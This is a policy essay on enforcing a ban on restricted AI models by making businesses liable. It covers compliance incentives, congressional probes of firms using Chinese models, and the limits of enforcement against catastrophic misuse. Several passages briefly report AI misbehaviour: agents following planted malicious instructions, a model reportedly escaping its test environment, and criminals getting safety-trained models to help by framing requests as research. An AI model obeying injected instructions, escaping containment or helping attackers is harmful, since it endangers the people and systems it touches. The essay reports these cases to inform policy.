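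The bank's fear of losing customers is realistic only if customers care that it used a restricted model. Armour and his colleagues found that British companies suffered little reputational damage when their misconduct harmed outsiders, so a bank might lose few customers over a model that endangered outsiders. Contracts are a stronger reason to obey. A corporate customer that has demanded a promise about restricted models can leave or claim compensation if the bank breaks it, even if the customer doesn't care about the purpose of the ban.

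Companies also obey for reasons that have little to do with the threat of penalties. In a 2005 study, Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms about environmental law and found that 63 per cent had taken some action after learning of a penalty against another company. But they concluded that most of the firms were already complying, and that news of penalties mainly reassured managers that it wasn't foolish to comply and reminded them to check their routines. Managers may exaggerate their good behaviour in a survey, though the finding fits the chemical plants that discharged far less than their permits allowed.

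Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is more pessimistic. He told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. He may be right about companies choosing between lawful products, but buying the cheaper one doesn't show that a company would break the law to save money.

Small firms have weaker reasons to obey, and compliance costs them more per employee. If legal advice, an inventory and blocking software cost $100,000 at any company, a bank with 20,000 employees pays $5 per employee and a start-up with 10 pays $10,000. Few start-ups would spend that much to find out whether they have a problem. A founder might read about the ban in the news, delete the one model she remembers and miss another inside a product she bought. A government could reduce these costs by publishing a free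 program that compares a company's files with the official list of banned models. Small firms that rent models from a host would have even less to do, because the host could check for them.

### What companies did under pressure in 2026

No law forbade Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash to use Chinese models, but the House committees' investigation shows how companies react when powerful people disapprove. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees wrote to the heads of Airbnb and Anysphere in April. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had said to the developers, and they asked for the employees responsible to attend a briefing. According to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the chairmen were mainly concerned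 by a remark that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had made the previous October, that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen.

The chairmen were harsh at first, saying in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that building products on these models threatened critical infrastructure. By the end of July, they were describing "productive discussions" with both companies, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

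DoorDash drew attention to itself on 6 July, when its co-founder Andy Fang wrote on social media that the company's internal system for reviewing code sent difficult tasks to an American model and easier ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this combination cost less than the all-Anthropic system it replaced and beat it on the company's own test. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) sent the company a letter giving it two weeks to list every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025, with versions, sources and any file fingerprints. They also asked for its security tests, risk assessments, monthly usage and costs, and any plans for replacing the models.

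A DoorDash spokesperson replied that the company supported American leadership in AI and wanted AI to benefit the real economy, not just the largest companies, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026).

The three companies seem to have changed how they describe their models more than the models themselves. In November, a year after Chesky's remark, Airbnb stressed to Reuters that it used few Chinese models and that its American providers kept the data separate. This addresses the worry that customers' data might go to China. It is less informative about how much Airbnb relies on the models, since a company can use a few models heavily.

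None of the three is known to have dropped a Chinese model because of the investigation. Anysphere went furthest, but it planned only to explore phasing such models out. Its owner, SpaceX, could lose military contracts. This fits the idea that contracts influence companies more than publicity does, though three companies are far too few to prove it. DoorDash could have replaced most of its Chinese models quickly, but apparently saw no need to while they were legal. Other companies may have switched without announcing it, since they would have had no reason to.

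### How many companies use Chinese models

The most quoted adoption figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* put Chinese models at 45 to 46 per cent of the business tokens that passed through OpenRouter in July 2026, and named Coinbase and Uber among the companies that had adopted them. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models and compare prices. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or that run Qwen on their own servers. OpenRouter also has customers outside the United States.

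Token counts are also a poor measure of a model's importance, because companies use cheap models for bulk work. Open Source For You gives typical prices of $0.18 per million tokens for Chinese models and $4 for American ones. At those prices, Chinese models with 45 per cent of the tokens would account for less than 4 per cent of spending.

Download counts give a similar figure but have different faults. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One company's automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while another company downloads it once and uses it for years. Neither figure measures the share of American businesses that use a Chinese model, which a government would want to know before deciding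 how many inspectors to hire.

Coinbase cut its AI bill nearly in half, which suggests why the share might be large. But its chief executive did not say how much of the reduction came from the Chinese models rather than other changes, so the figure is better evidence that companies believe in the savings than of their exact size.

### Staff who use AI without permission

Even a company that wants to obey may not be able to control its staff. Staff use of AI tools without their employer's approval, known as shadow AI, seems to be common. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to breaking company policy with it, for example by putting company information into free public tools. More than half had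 hidden their use of AI. Only about 40 per cent of employees said their workplace had a policy on generative AI. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it stands to gain from alarming results, but university researchers ran the survey, and people are more likely to hide rule-breaking than to invent it.

Other surveys measure unapproved use less directly. In a Gallup survey of American workers in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 37 per cent said their organization had adopted it. Nearly a quarter did not know whether it had. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024 and found that 83 per cent used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47 per cent where employers did not. Many in the second group may still have had permission to use them.

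Most shadow AI use is people typing into a chatbot in a web browser. An employee could break a model ban the same way, by using DeepSeek's website. The company can block the website, but it can't stop employees from using DeepSeek on their phones. Very few employees could install a model as large as Heron without help from IT, though a small restricted model will run on a good laptop. Shadow AI is therefore riskiest among engineers and for hosted foreign chatbots. An employer could probably reduce the risk most by offering an approved tool that is nearly as good, because staff would then gain less from breaking the rule.

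### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to cut off Italian users of ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists used the block to study how much work people lost and how quickly they found a way around it. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each person does and when.

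Early coverage relied on *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), but Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced its results. The paper compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. It found that on the first two working days of the ban, the share of Italian programmers with a listed employer or other organization who published a finished version of a program fell by about half, from about 2.4 per cent a day to 1.2 per cent.

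The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), has a larger sample and a different result. It followed more than 36,000 programmers for four working days before the ban and four after it began. It found no significant change in overall output, though Italians closed fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers produced more. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these programmers down, or that it had distracted them.

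Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They compared all 88,022 GitHub developers they could identify in Italy, France and Portugal, and estimated that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 per cent. It also made developers less likely to pick up new programming languages. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because projects take weeks and a four-day study may miss delays to them. A 6.4 per cent loss is modest, and a ban on one model would reduce productivity less if a close substitute remained available. The loss could be larger today than in 2023, because programmers now give AI far more of their work.

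The block was easy to get around. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped on the first working day of the block. The use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, also jumped. Not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and nobody has daily figures for actual use. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organizations forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers and networks, so people probably used them mostly at home and on their own devices.

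The Italian case favours liability for businesses. Italy put its duty on OpenAI and did not threaten users or their employers with penalties, and individuals quickly looked for VPNs to get around the restriction. A company that faced a penalty would have a reason to block VPNs on its own network. The Italian data can't show how well this would work, since no company had to try it, and blocking VPNs would not stop someone from using a model they had already downloaded.

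### When an employer should answer for its staff

Under American law, a company is generally criminally liable when an employee breaks the law while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even against instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that had not paid into a fund to attract conventions, even though his managers had told him not to take part in such pressure. A federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction.

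Other laws let a careful employer defend itself. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company whose staff pay bribes on its behalf is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Requiring the company to prove this makes sense because it holds the records.

A defence like this would suit a model ban, but only if courts looked beyond the written policy. Almost half of the AI users in Gillespie's survey had broken such a policy. If having one were enough, a company could forbid Heron in its handbook, then praise a team for cutting its computing bill without checking whether it had used Heron. But a company would have less reason to search its servers if no precautions counted, as Arlen argued. Courts could ask whether the company blocked the file, searched for it, disciplined people who used it and gave staff a workable alternative.

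| What happened | Should the employer pay a penalty? |
|---|---|
| A team builds Heron into a product, and its manager knows | Yes |
| An engineer runs Heron on a company server, against a policy that nobody enforces | Yes |
| An engineer hides Heron from a company that blocks the file and searches its servers | No, provided the company removes and reports it once found |
| An employee asks Heron a work question on a personal phone | No, unless managers encouraged it |

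Exempting employers from liability for what staff do on their personal phones would leave some forbidden use unpunished, and a dishonest manager could hint that staff should do such work at home. But if employers were liable for it, they would have to monitor people's private devices, which would be a serious invasion of privacy just to catch an occasional question to a chatbot.

### The cost of too much caution

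A company that fears breaking a vague rule may give up things the rule allows. The bank's lawyers dropped the small model trained on Heron's answers without knowing whether the order covered it. If many companies did the same, they could hurt small AI suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when enforcement of Europe's data protection law began in 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, by 15 per cent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A ban on an AI model might likewise push companies towards the largest AI developers at first, and for longer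 if the government enforced it visibly.

Some caution is worthwhile whatever the law requires. TechRepublic describes a test by NIST, the US standards institute, in which AI agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A company would be sensible to keep that model away from its payment systems. But the result applies only to the versions NIST tested, so it is a poor reason to stop a different Chinese model from summarising support calls.

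Sacks's charge against the closed labs was part of a wider public argument in July 2026 about competition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed the industry letter of 24 July, which argued that open weights help competition and give customers more control over their data. Nearly 200 start-ups also objected that losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the big vendors. Many of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Microsoft rents out machines to run them on.

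Anthropic did not sign the letter, and it stands to gain if open models disappear. But Amodei wrote three days later that the company had never advocated banning them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

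His proposal would not affect most businesses, because tasks like sorting emails do not take a model powerful enough to need a test. It would be harder on the strongest open models. If a Chinese developer refused the test and companies could not use untested models, they would in effect be banned from using that developer's models. If the test were mandatory only for American developers, Chinese models would gain an advantage. So the dispute with Sacks is largely about where the government sets the threshold and whether an open model has a fair chance of passing. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the House committees cited, behind six Chinese ones. This suggests that a threshold set too low would leave companies with noticeably weaker choices.

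Representative Moolenaar supports the milder plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. He told Reuters that disclosure was "an important step in managing the potential risks", which he said remain even when a company runs the model on its own infrastructure. In a letter to DoorDash, his committee accepts that such models can be cheaper and easier to adapt, and calls for tailored safeguards in sensitive uses. Disclosure would let companies keep useful models and let customers judge the risk for themselves.

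The investigation shows a problem with relying on companies to be open. Chesky and Fang had talked publicly about their Chinese models, and an outside developer had exposed Anysphere's. Companies that said nothing received no letter. Other executives may well decide to keep quiet, and a disclosure rule that officials enforced only against well-known brands would also encourage silence. Yearly statements from all large companies would help inspectors and make honesty less risky, because no company would stand out just for answering.

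## Where organizational liability fails for AI

The BSA did not need every company to comply. If 99 in 100 businesses had paid for their software, publishers would have lost about 1 per cent of their sales and could have pursued the remaining businesses later. But a government may restrict an AI model because a single user could cause a disaster with it, in which case 99 per cent compliance may not be enough.

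### When one violator is enough

Suppose that 10,000 organizations could run a restricted model and 99 per cent of them obey the ban, which leaves 100. If each of the 100 has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with the model, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

| Share that obeys | Organizations still using the model | Chance of at least one disaster |
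|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1% |

The ban achieves more than these figures suggest. Without it, the 10,000 organizations would cause 100 disasters on average, and with 99 per cent compliance they would cause one. If the disaster is a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week, avoiding 99 of them is a large gain. The 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster matters most if the world could not recover from even one, as with a sufficiently bad engineered pandemic.

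The example also assumes a very high risk per organization. If each organization has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the total risk without a ban is about 1 per cent, and 99 per cent compliance cuts it to about 0.01 per cent. The ban then removes 99 per cent of the risk, just as the same compliance would remove 99 per cent of unpaid licences. Nobody knows the actual risk per organization for any current model.

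A larger potential disaster justifies more government spending on enforcement, but it does not make a company harder to deter. In Becker's model, a company that would save $2 million by breaking the rules needs the same penalty whether the AI model could leak emails or help start a pandemic. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a user with a 1 per cent chance of causing one imposes an expected cost of $1 billion, compared with $300 for an unlicensed copy of Office. Standard audits of 20 per cent of mid-sized and large firms would cost about $720 million a year, and would be worth the money if they stopped one such user.

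The most important assumption is that the violators are as dangerous as the organizations that comply. Suppose instead that 9,995 of the organizations have a one in a million chance each, and the other five have a 20 per cent chance each. Without a ban, the total risk is 68 per cent. If 99 per cent comply, 100 organizations still use the model, and the risk depends on how many of those five are among them.

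| Who disobeys | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 nearly harmless start-ups that want cheaper AI | 0.01% |
| 100 organizations at random | About 1% |
| All five dangerous organizations and 95 nearly harmless ones | 67% |

For accidents, the 0.01 per cent case is probably closer to the truth. A company might give an AI agent too much access and lose control of it. MacCarthy mentions cybersecurity researchers who said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. The companies that run the most agents tend to be large, and large companies have the most reason to obey a ban.

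For deliberate attacks, the 67 per cent case is closer. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, that the people who know how to make a bioweapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. AI could give the second group the skills of the first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI could enable far more damage by a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A ban on business use would have applied to Aum, which ran businesses including computer shops, but it is hard to imagine the cult obeying it.

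The harm from terrorists' use of AI has so far been spread across many small cases. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a group that tracks terrorist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. These are linked to more than 70 deaths, or roughly two per case, and some of the attackers might have killed as many people without AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major attack as a credible concern, and a short record without one is weak evidence that none will happen.

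If the harm stays spread out, each user who gives up the model reduces the harm a little, so the comparison with software holds fairly well. But the ban helps only if it applies to the people who cause the harm, and most of them are not businesses.

### Who would still have the model

The BSA could ignore home users because each one cost a publisher a few licence fees. But a ban on an AI model that is enforced only against organizations won't stop an individual from using the model at home to plan an attack, unless the model is too big to run there.

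The largest models are far too big for any single chip to hold. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, says Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. It says that even a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips is not realistic, because the weights alone would fill the memory. But the chip maker AMD has published instructions for running Kimi K3 on eight of its newer chips, which together hold about 2.5 terabytes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service, but an attacker has no customers to serve and could use one server.

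Few individuals could afford to buy such a server, but renting one is much cheaper. At an illustrative price of $5 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost about $6,700 a week. A criminal gang could easily pay that, so identity checks by cloud companies would be a more useful barrier than hardware prices. The Combating Terrorism Center article calls the size of these models "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because somebody abroad could host a version without safeguards and sell access to it.

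Small models quickly catch up with larger ones. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers may tune small models to do well on standard tests, so the real delay could be longer. If the delay is still about a year, a government that restricts a large model because of a dangerous ability has about a year before a model with a similar ability can run on a home computer.

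British and American government testers tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out a cyberattack on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and a 32-step path through it. According to NIST, the model reached step 17 on average, the most capable American models reached 28.5, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that GLM-5.2, which the testers considered the best open-weight model for such work in June 2026, had reached step 11. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once someone had given it directions and access to the network. They did not test it against human defenders. It looks more like a tool for extortion than for bringing down a power grid, though its developer, Moonshot, has since released a stronger model.

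Some criminals use closed models. A hacker described in Lawfare used two, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and met little resistance because of how he framed his requests. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers claimed to have an independent model, ran on commercial hosted models with their safeguards bypassed. A ban on open-weight models in business would not have affected either case. Criminals also use open-weight models. The attack on South Korean banks reportedly used a DeepSeek model, and the security company Flashpoint says that individual attackers increasingly run automated tools on their own machines. The public record probably understates criminal use of open-weight models, because the provider of a hosted model can detect and report misuse, but no provider has logs of what an attacker runs at home.

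The Lawfare article argues that the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. If so, stricter providers may push criminals towards open-weight models, and a duty on businesses would not restrict how criminals use those models.

Other users are also hard to hold liable. An attacker can register a judgment-proof company, rent servers in its name and abandon it when it is fined. A foreign firm that sells nothing to Americans can ignore an American ban. If it does sell to them, the government can at least hold its American customers liable for using a product built on a restricted model. Liability is least effective against foreign intelligence services. China can download a Chinese model openly, and sanctions against North Korea are already so severe that one more offence would hardly change its behaviour.

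### Harsher punishment for harmful use

prinz's proposal tried to cover some of these people by adding severe criminal penalties for anyone who harms others with a non-approved model. For the worst crimes, this would add very little. American law already allows life imprisonment for using a biological weapon, and an attacker who accepts that risk will not be put off by a separate charge about the model. A fraudster who expects two years in prison might take an extra five more seriously.

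Tying the penalty to the model's approval would also spare criminals who use approved models. The hacker in the Lawfare article would have escaped it because he used mainstream American models. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that about a third of nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models gave real help with violent plans, and that presenting a request as research instead of an intention to cause harm raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. So an attacker may be able to get help from an approved model. A longer sentence for using any AI model in a serious crime would cover these cases, and prosecutors would not have to prove which model was used.

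Penalties that apply only after harm also do little to make ordinary businesses careful. Suppose a company saves $120,000 a year by using a restricted model and has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. Even if its owners dreaded the punishment as much as losing $1 billion, the expected penalty would be only $1,000, so they would keep the model. In 1984 Shavell argued that rules that apply before an accident work better than liability afterwards when the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay, or when that party may escape a lawsuit. Both conditions are likely here. The criminal half of prinz's proposal therefore cannot replace the ban on business use, even for accidents.

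Punishing people who knowingly supply an attacker would be more useful. The owner of a hosting company, for example, may have a family and a house and not want to die for somebody else's cause, so the threat of prison may deter them even when it doesn't deter the attacker.

### Agreements between states

An agreement with China could stop some dangerous models before anyone downloads them, because China's government can give orders to the developers. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is possible if it stays narrow and technical. He points out that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. In August 2026, he saw the AI safety talks planned for September as a good place to start.

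China is also considering a suitable legal power. According to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, its commerce ministry proposed in October that developers should need government approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source technology would get automatic approval under the draft, and Brand and Lambert think the alarm about the proposal was overblown. People they trust suspect its real purpose is to stop foreigners from buying Chinese start-ups. Still, a government with an approval system could later refuse a model that failed a safety test.

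The two governments have the best chance of agreeing about engineered diseases, because a pandemic would kill people in both countries. Agreeing about cyberattacks would be much harder, because each wants to be able to carry them out against the other. The United States would also have to restrain its own companies. Amazon released the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December, and other countries, including France and the United Arab Emirates, have developers that publish weights. An agreement between two countries would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it. The delay could still help a lot if defenders used it to fix software or stockpile vaccines.

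### Nobody is losing licence fees

The Business Software Alliance funded itself with settlements, and its members sold licences to the companies it caught using unlicensed software. No one has an obvious financial incentive like this to enforce a ban on a free model, because Alibaba loses nothing when an American company runs Qwen illegally. The possible victims of a future attack cannot complain either, because they do not know that they would be the ones harmed. Enforcement would therefore depend on an agency's budget and willingness to pursue cases. New York's hiring law drew two complaints in two years, which suggests that there may be little enforcement.

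But closed developers do have money at stake, and they could profit from tracking down businesses that use restricted models. A firm that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay Anthropic about $4.8 million a year at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, while the BSA's average settlement in 2008 was about $16,000. Each developer would worry that the business would switch to a rival's model instead of its own, but developers could share the cost of enforcement through a trade group, as software publishers did.

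AI developers lack a right to sue businesses for running a competitor's model. Adobe owns the copyright in Acrobat, but Anthropic owns nothing in Kimi unless Moonshot copied something from Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Bessent has warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", and the Atlantic Council article by Schnapper-Casteras recommends prosecuting trade-secret theft and the use of fraudulent accounts instead of banning models. American law also allows the owner of a trade secret to sue anyone who uses it knowing that it was improperly obtained. A developer that could prove theft might warn companies that run the copied model, then sue those that kept using it.

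This would be difficult because the developer would have to show that answers it sells to any customer contain a secret. Schnapper-Casteras points out that whether training on another model's outputs is theft depends on how a company got access to them. The approach would also do nothing about a dangerous model that its developer built honestly.

Competitors could also report a company that breaks the ban. If one delivery company saves $4.6 million a year with a restricted model, its law-abiding rivals have a reason to complain, and they may hear about the model from staff who change jobs. Germany lets businesses sue competitors that gain an advantage by breaking certain laws. Some German lawyers abused this by sending mass demands over trivial mistakes on websites, and parliament restricted the practice in 2020. A competitor could also be wrong, as the head of Sionic AI was when he accused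 Upstage of copying a Chinese model. A law could reduce both problems by requiring some evidence and making anyone who knowingly files a false complaint pay the other side's costs.

In the United States, federal courts generally hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, so a competitor that lost sales would have a much better chance than a citizen who feared a pandemic. Qui tam suits avoid this problem because the whistleblower sues over the government's injury, but it is uncertain whether these suits are constitutional.

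State courts can be more flexible about who can sue. Since 1986, California's Proposition 65 has let private citizens sue businesses that fail to warn people about toxic chemicals, and those who sue can keep a quarter of the civil penalties. The law has led to thousands of legal notices a year, which shows that lawmakers can create private enforcers where none existed. Critics say that much of the money goes to lawyers and that many cases concern tiny exposures. Because private enforcers are paid by results, they have no reason to pursue a dangerous violation over a harmless one that is easier to prove.

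The same would probably happen under a model ban, since lawyers would again favour well-documented cases against companies that can pay. Private enforcement could work well for keeping a model out of commerce, but the police and intelligence services would still have to search for dangerous users.

### Investigations and short-lived models

A copy of Photoshop stayed useful for years, so the BSA could spend a year or two on a case. AI models become outdated faster. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 100 days later, on 4 November. In between, the electronics company Xiaomi released a model that *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) described as the best open-weight model in the world. Its lead lasted about six weeks at most. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored better against the leading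 closed models than any previous open-weight model had.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far several open-weight models trailed closed ones by counting the days between each model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on a common index. The table adds how long each model had left before it was six months behind, an arbitrary limit for being near the frontier.

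| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | Days left until it was six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 119 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | 112 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 53 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 8 |

Epoch AI's averages are similar. Its *Open-weight models* put the gap at around three months in October 2025, and a later estimate put the average since January 2026 at four months. A typical leading open-weight model therefore has two or three months left by this definition. Developers may also have had better unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

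Few legal processes are quick, so by the time a court fined a company for using Kimi K3, the company would probably have switched to another model. The House committees spent seven months investigating companies that had done nothing illegal. The median health care whistleblower suit took 2.6 years, and the Commerce Department's case against Kaspersky took nearly three years.

A delayed fine can still deter a company, because companies base their decisions on what they expect to happen later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, raising the fine by 28 per cent would make up for a delay of 2.6 years. This works for a bank, but a start-up's founders may not expect the business to last that long.

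As a banned model falls behind the frontier, companies also have less reason to break the ban, since newer permitted models become as good and often cheaper. But the old model does not become safe, because Kimi K3 can do everything in December that it could do in July, although defenders may have fixed some of the weaknesses it would exploit. A list of models restricted for dangerous abilities would therefore keep growing, and companies would have to keep checking for models that nobody had much commercial reason to use.

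The bigger delay may come before any investigation, when officials decide what to restrict. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Congress barred the Pentagon from using the company's AI 11 months later, and the Department of Homeland Security issued its order 21 months after the release. Both rules cover the company's later models, so officials do not have to start again with each release. But Brand and Lambert note that it is unclear how the department's order applies to DeepSeek models that others have retrained, or to other models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

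If models instead require approval, each new model stays forbidden until officials have checked it, so companies have to wait to use even harmless ones. A 60-day review of Kimi K3 would have taken up more than half the time before its successor arrived. Officials could shorten the wait by quickly approving models clearly weaker than ones they had already tested.

Officials could also order a company to stop using a suspect model within days and decide on the fine later. The order against Anthropic took effect the same day, but it also showed that acting so quickly can do harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), it frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries. A mistaken order against one business would harm far fewer people, but could still be serious if the model was part of a product that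 took six months to change. The business should therefore be able to challenge the order quickly in court. Even so, officials cannot order a company to stop using a hidden model they have not found.

### The scheme against its three aims

Organizational liability works best for restrictions on ordinary commerce, because these can achieve their aim despite some cheating, and because competitors and staff have reasons to report cheating.

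Critical systems can tolerate much less cheating, but inspectors could visit some of them often. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, and the 900 inspectors in the earlier estimate could visit each one about twice a year if they did nothing else. But the country has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny, and the same inspectors would need more than eight years to visit them all. Inspections would also do nothing to stop outside attackers.

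For catastrophic misuse, the most the scheme can do is reduce accidents by companies and make large models harder to rent.

| | Ordinary commerce | Government and critical systems | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one violator defeat the aim? | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Does the duty cover the people who matter? | Mostly | Yes for operators, no for outside attackers | Only for accidents by companies |
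| Who has a reason to enforce it? | Competitors, closed developers and paid informants | The government as customer or regulator | Mainly police and intelligence services |
| Can enforcement come in time? | Usually | Yes, with frequent inspections and stop orders | Rarely |
| Score | Good | Fair | Poor |
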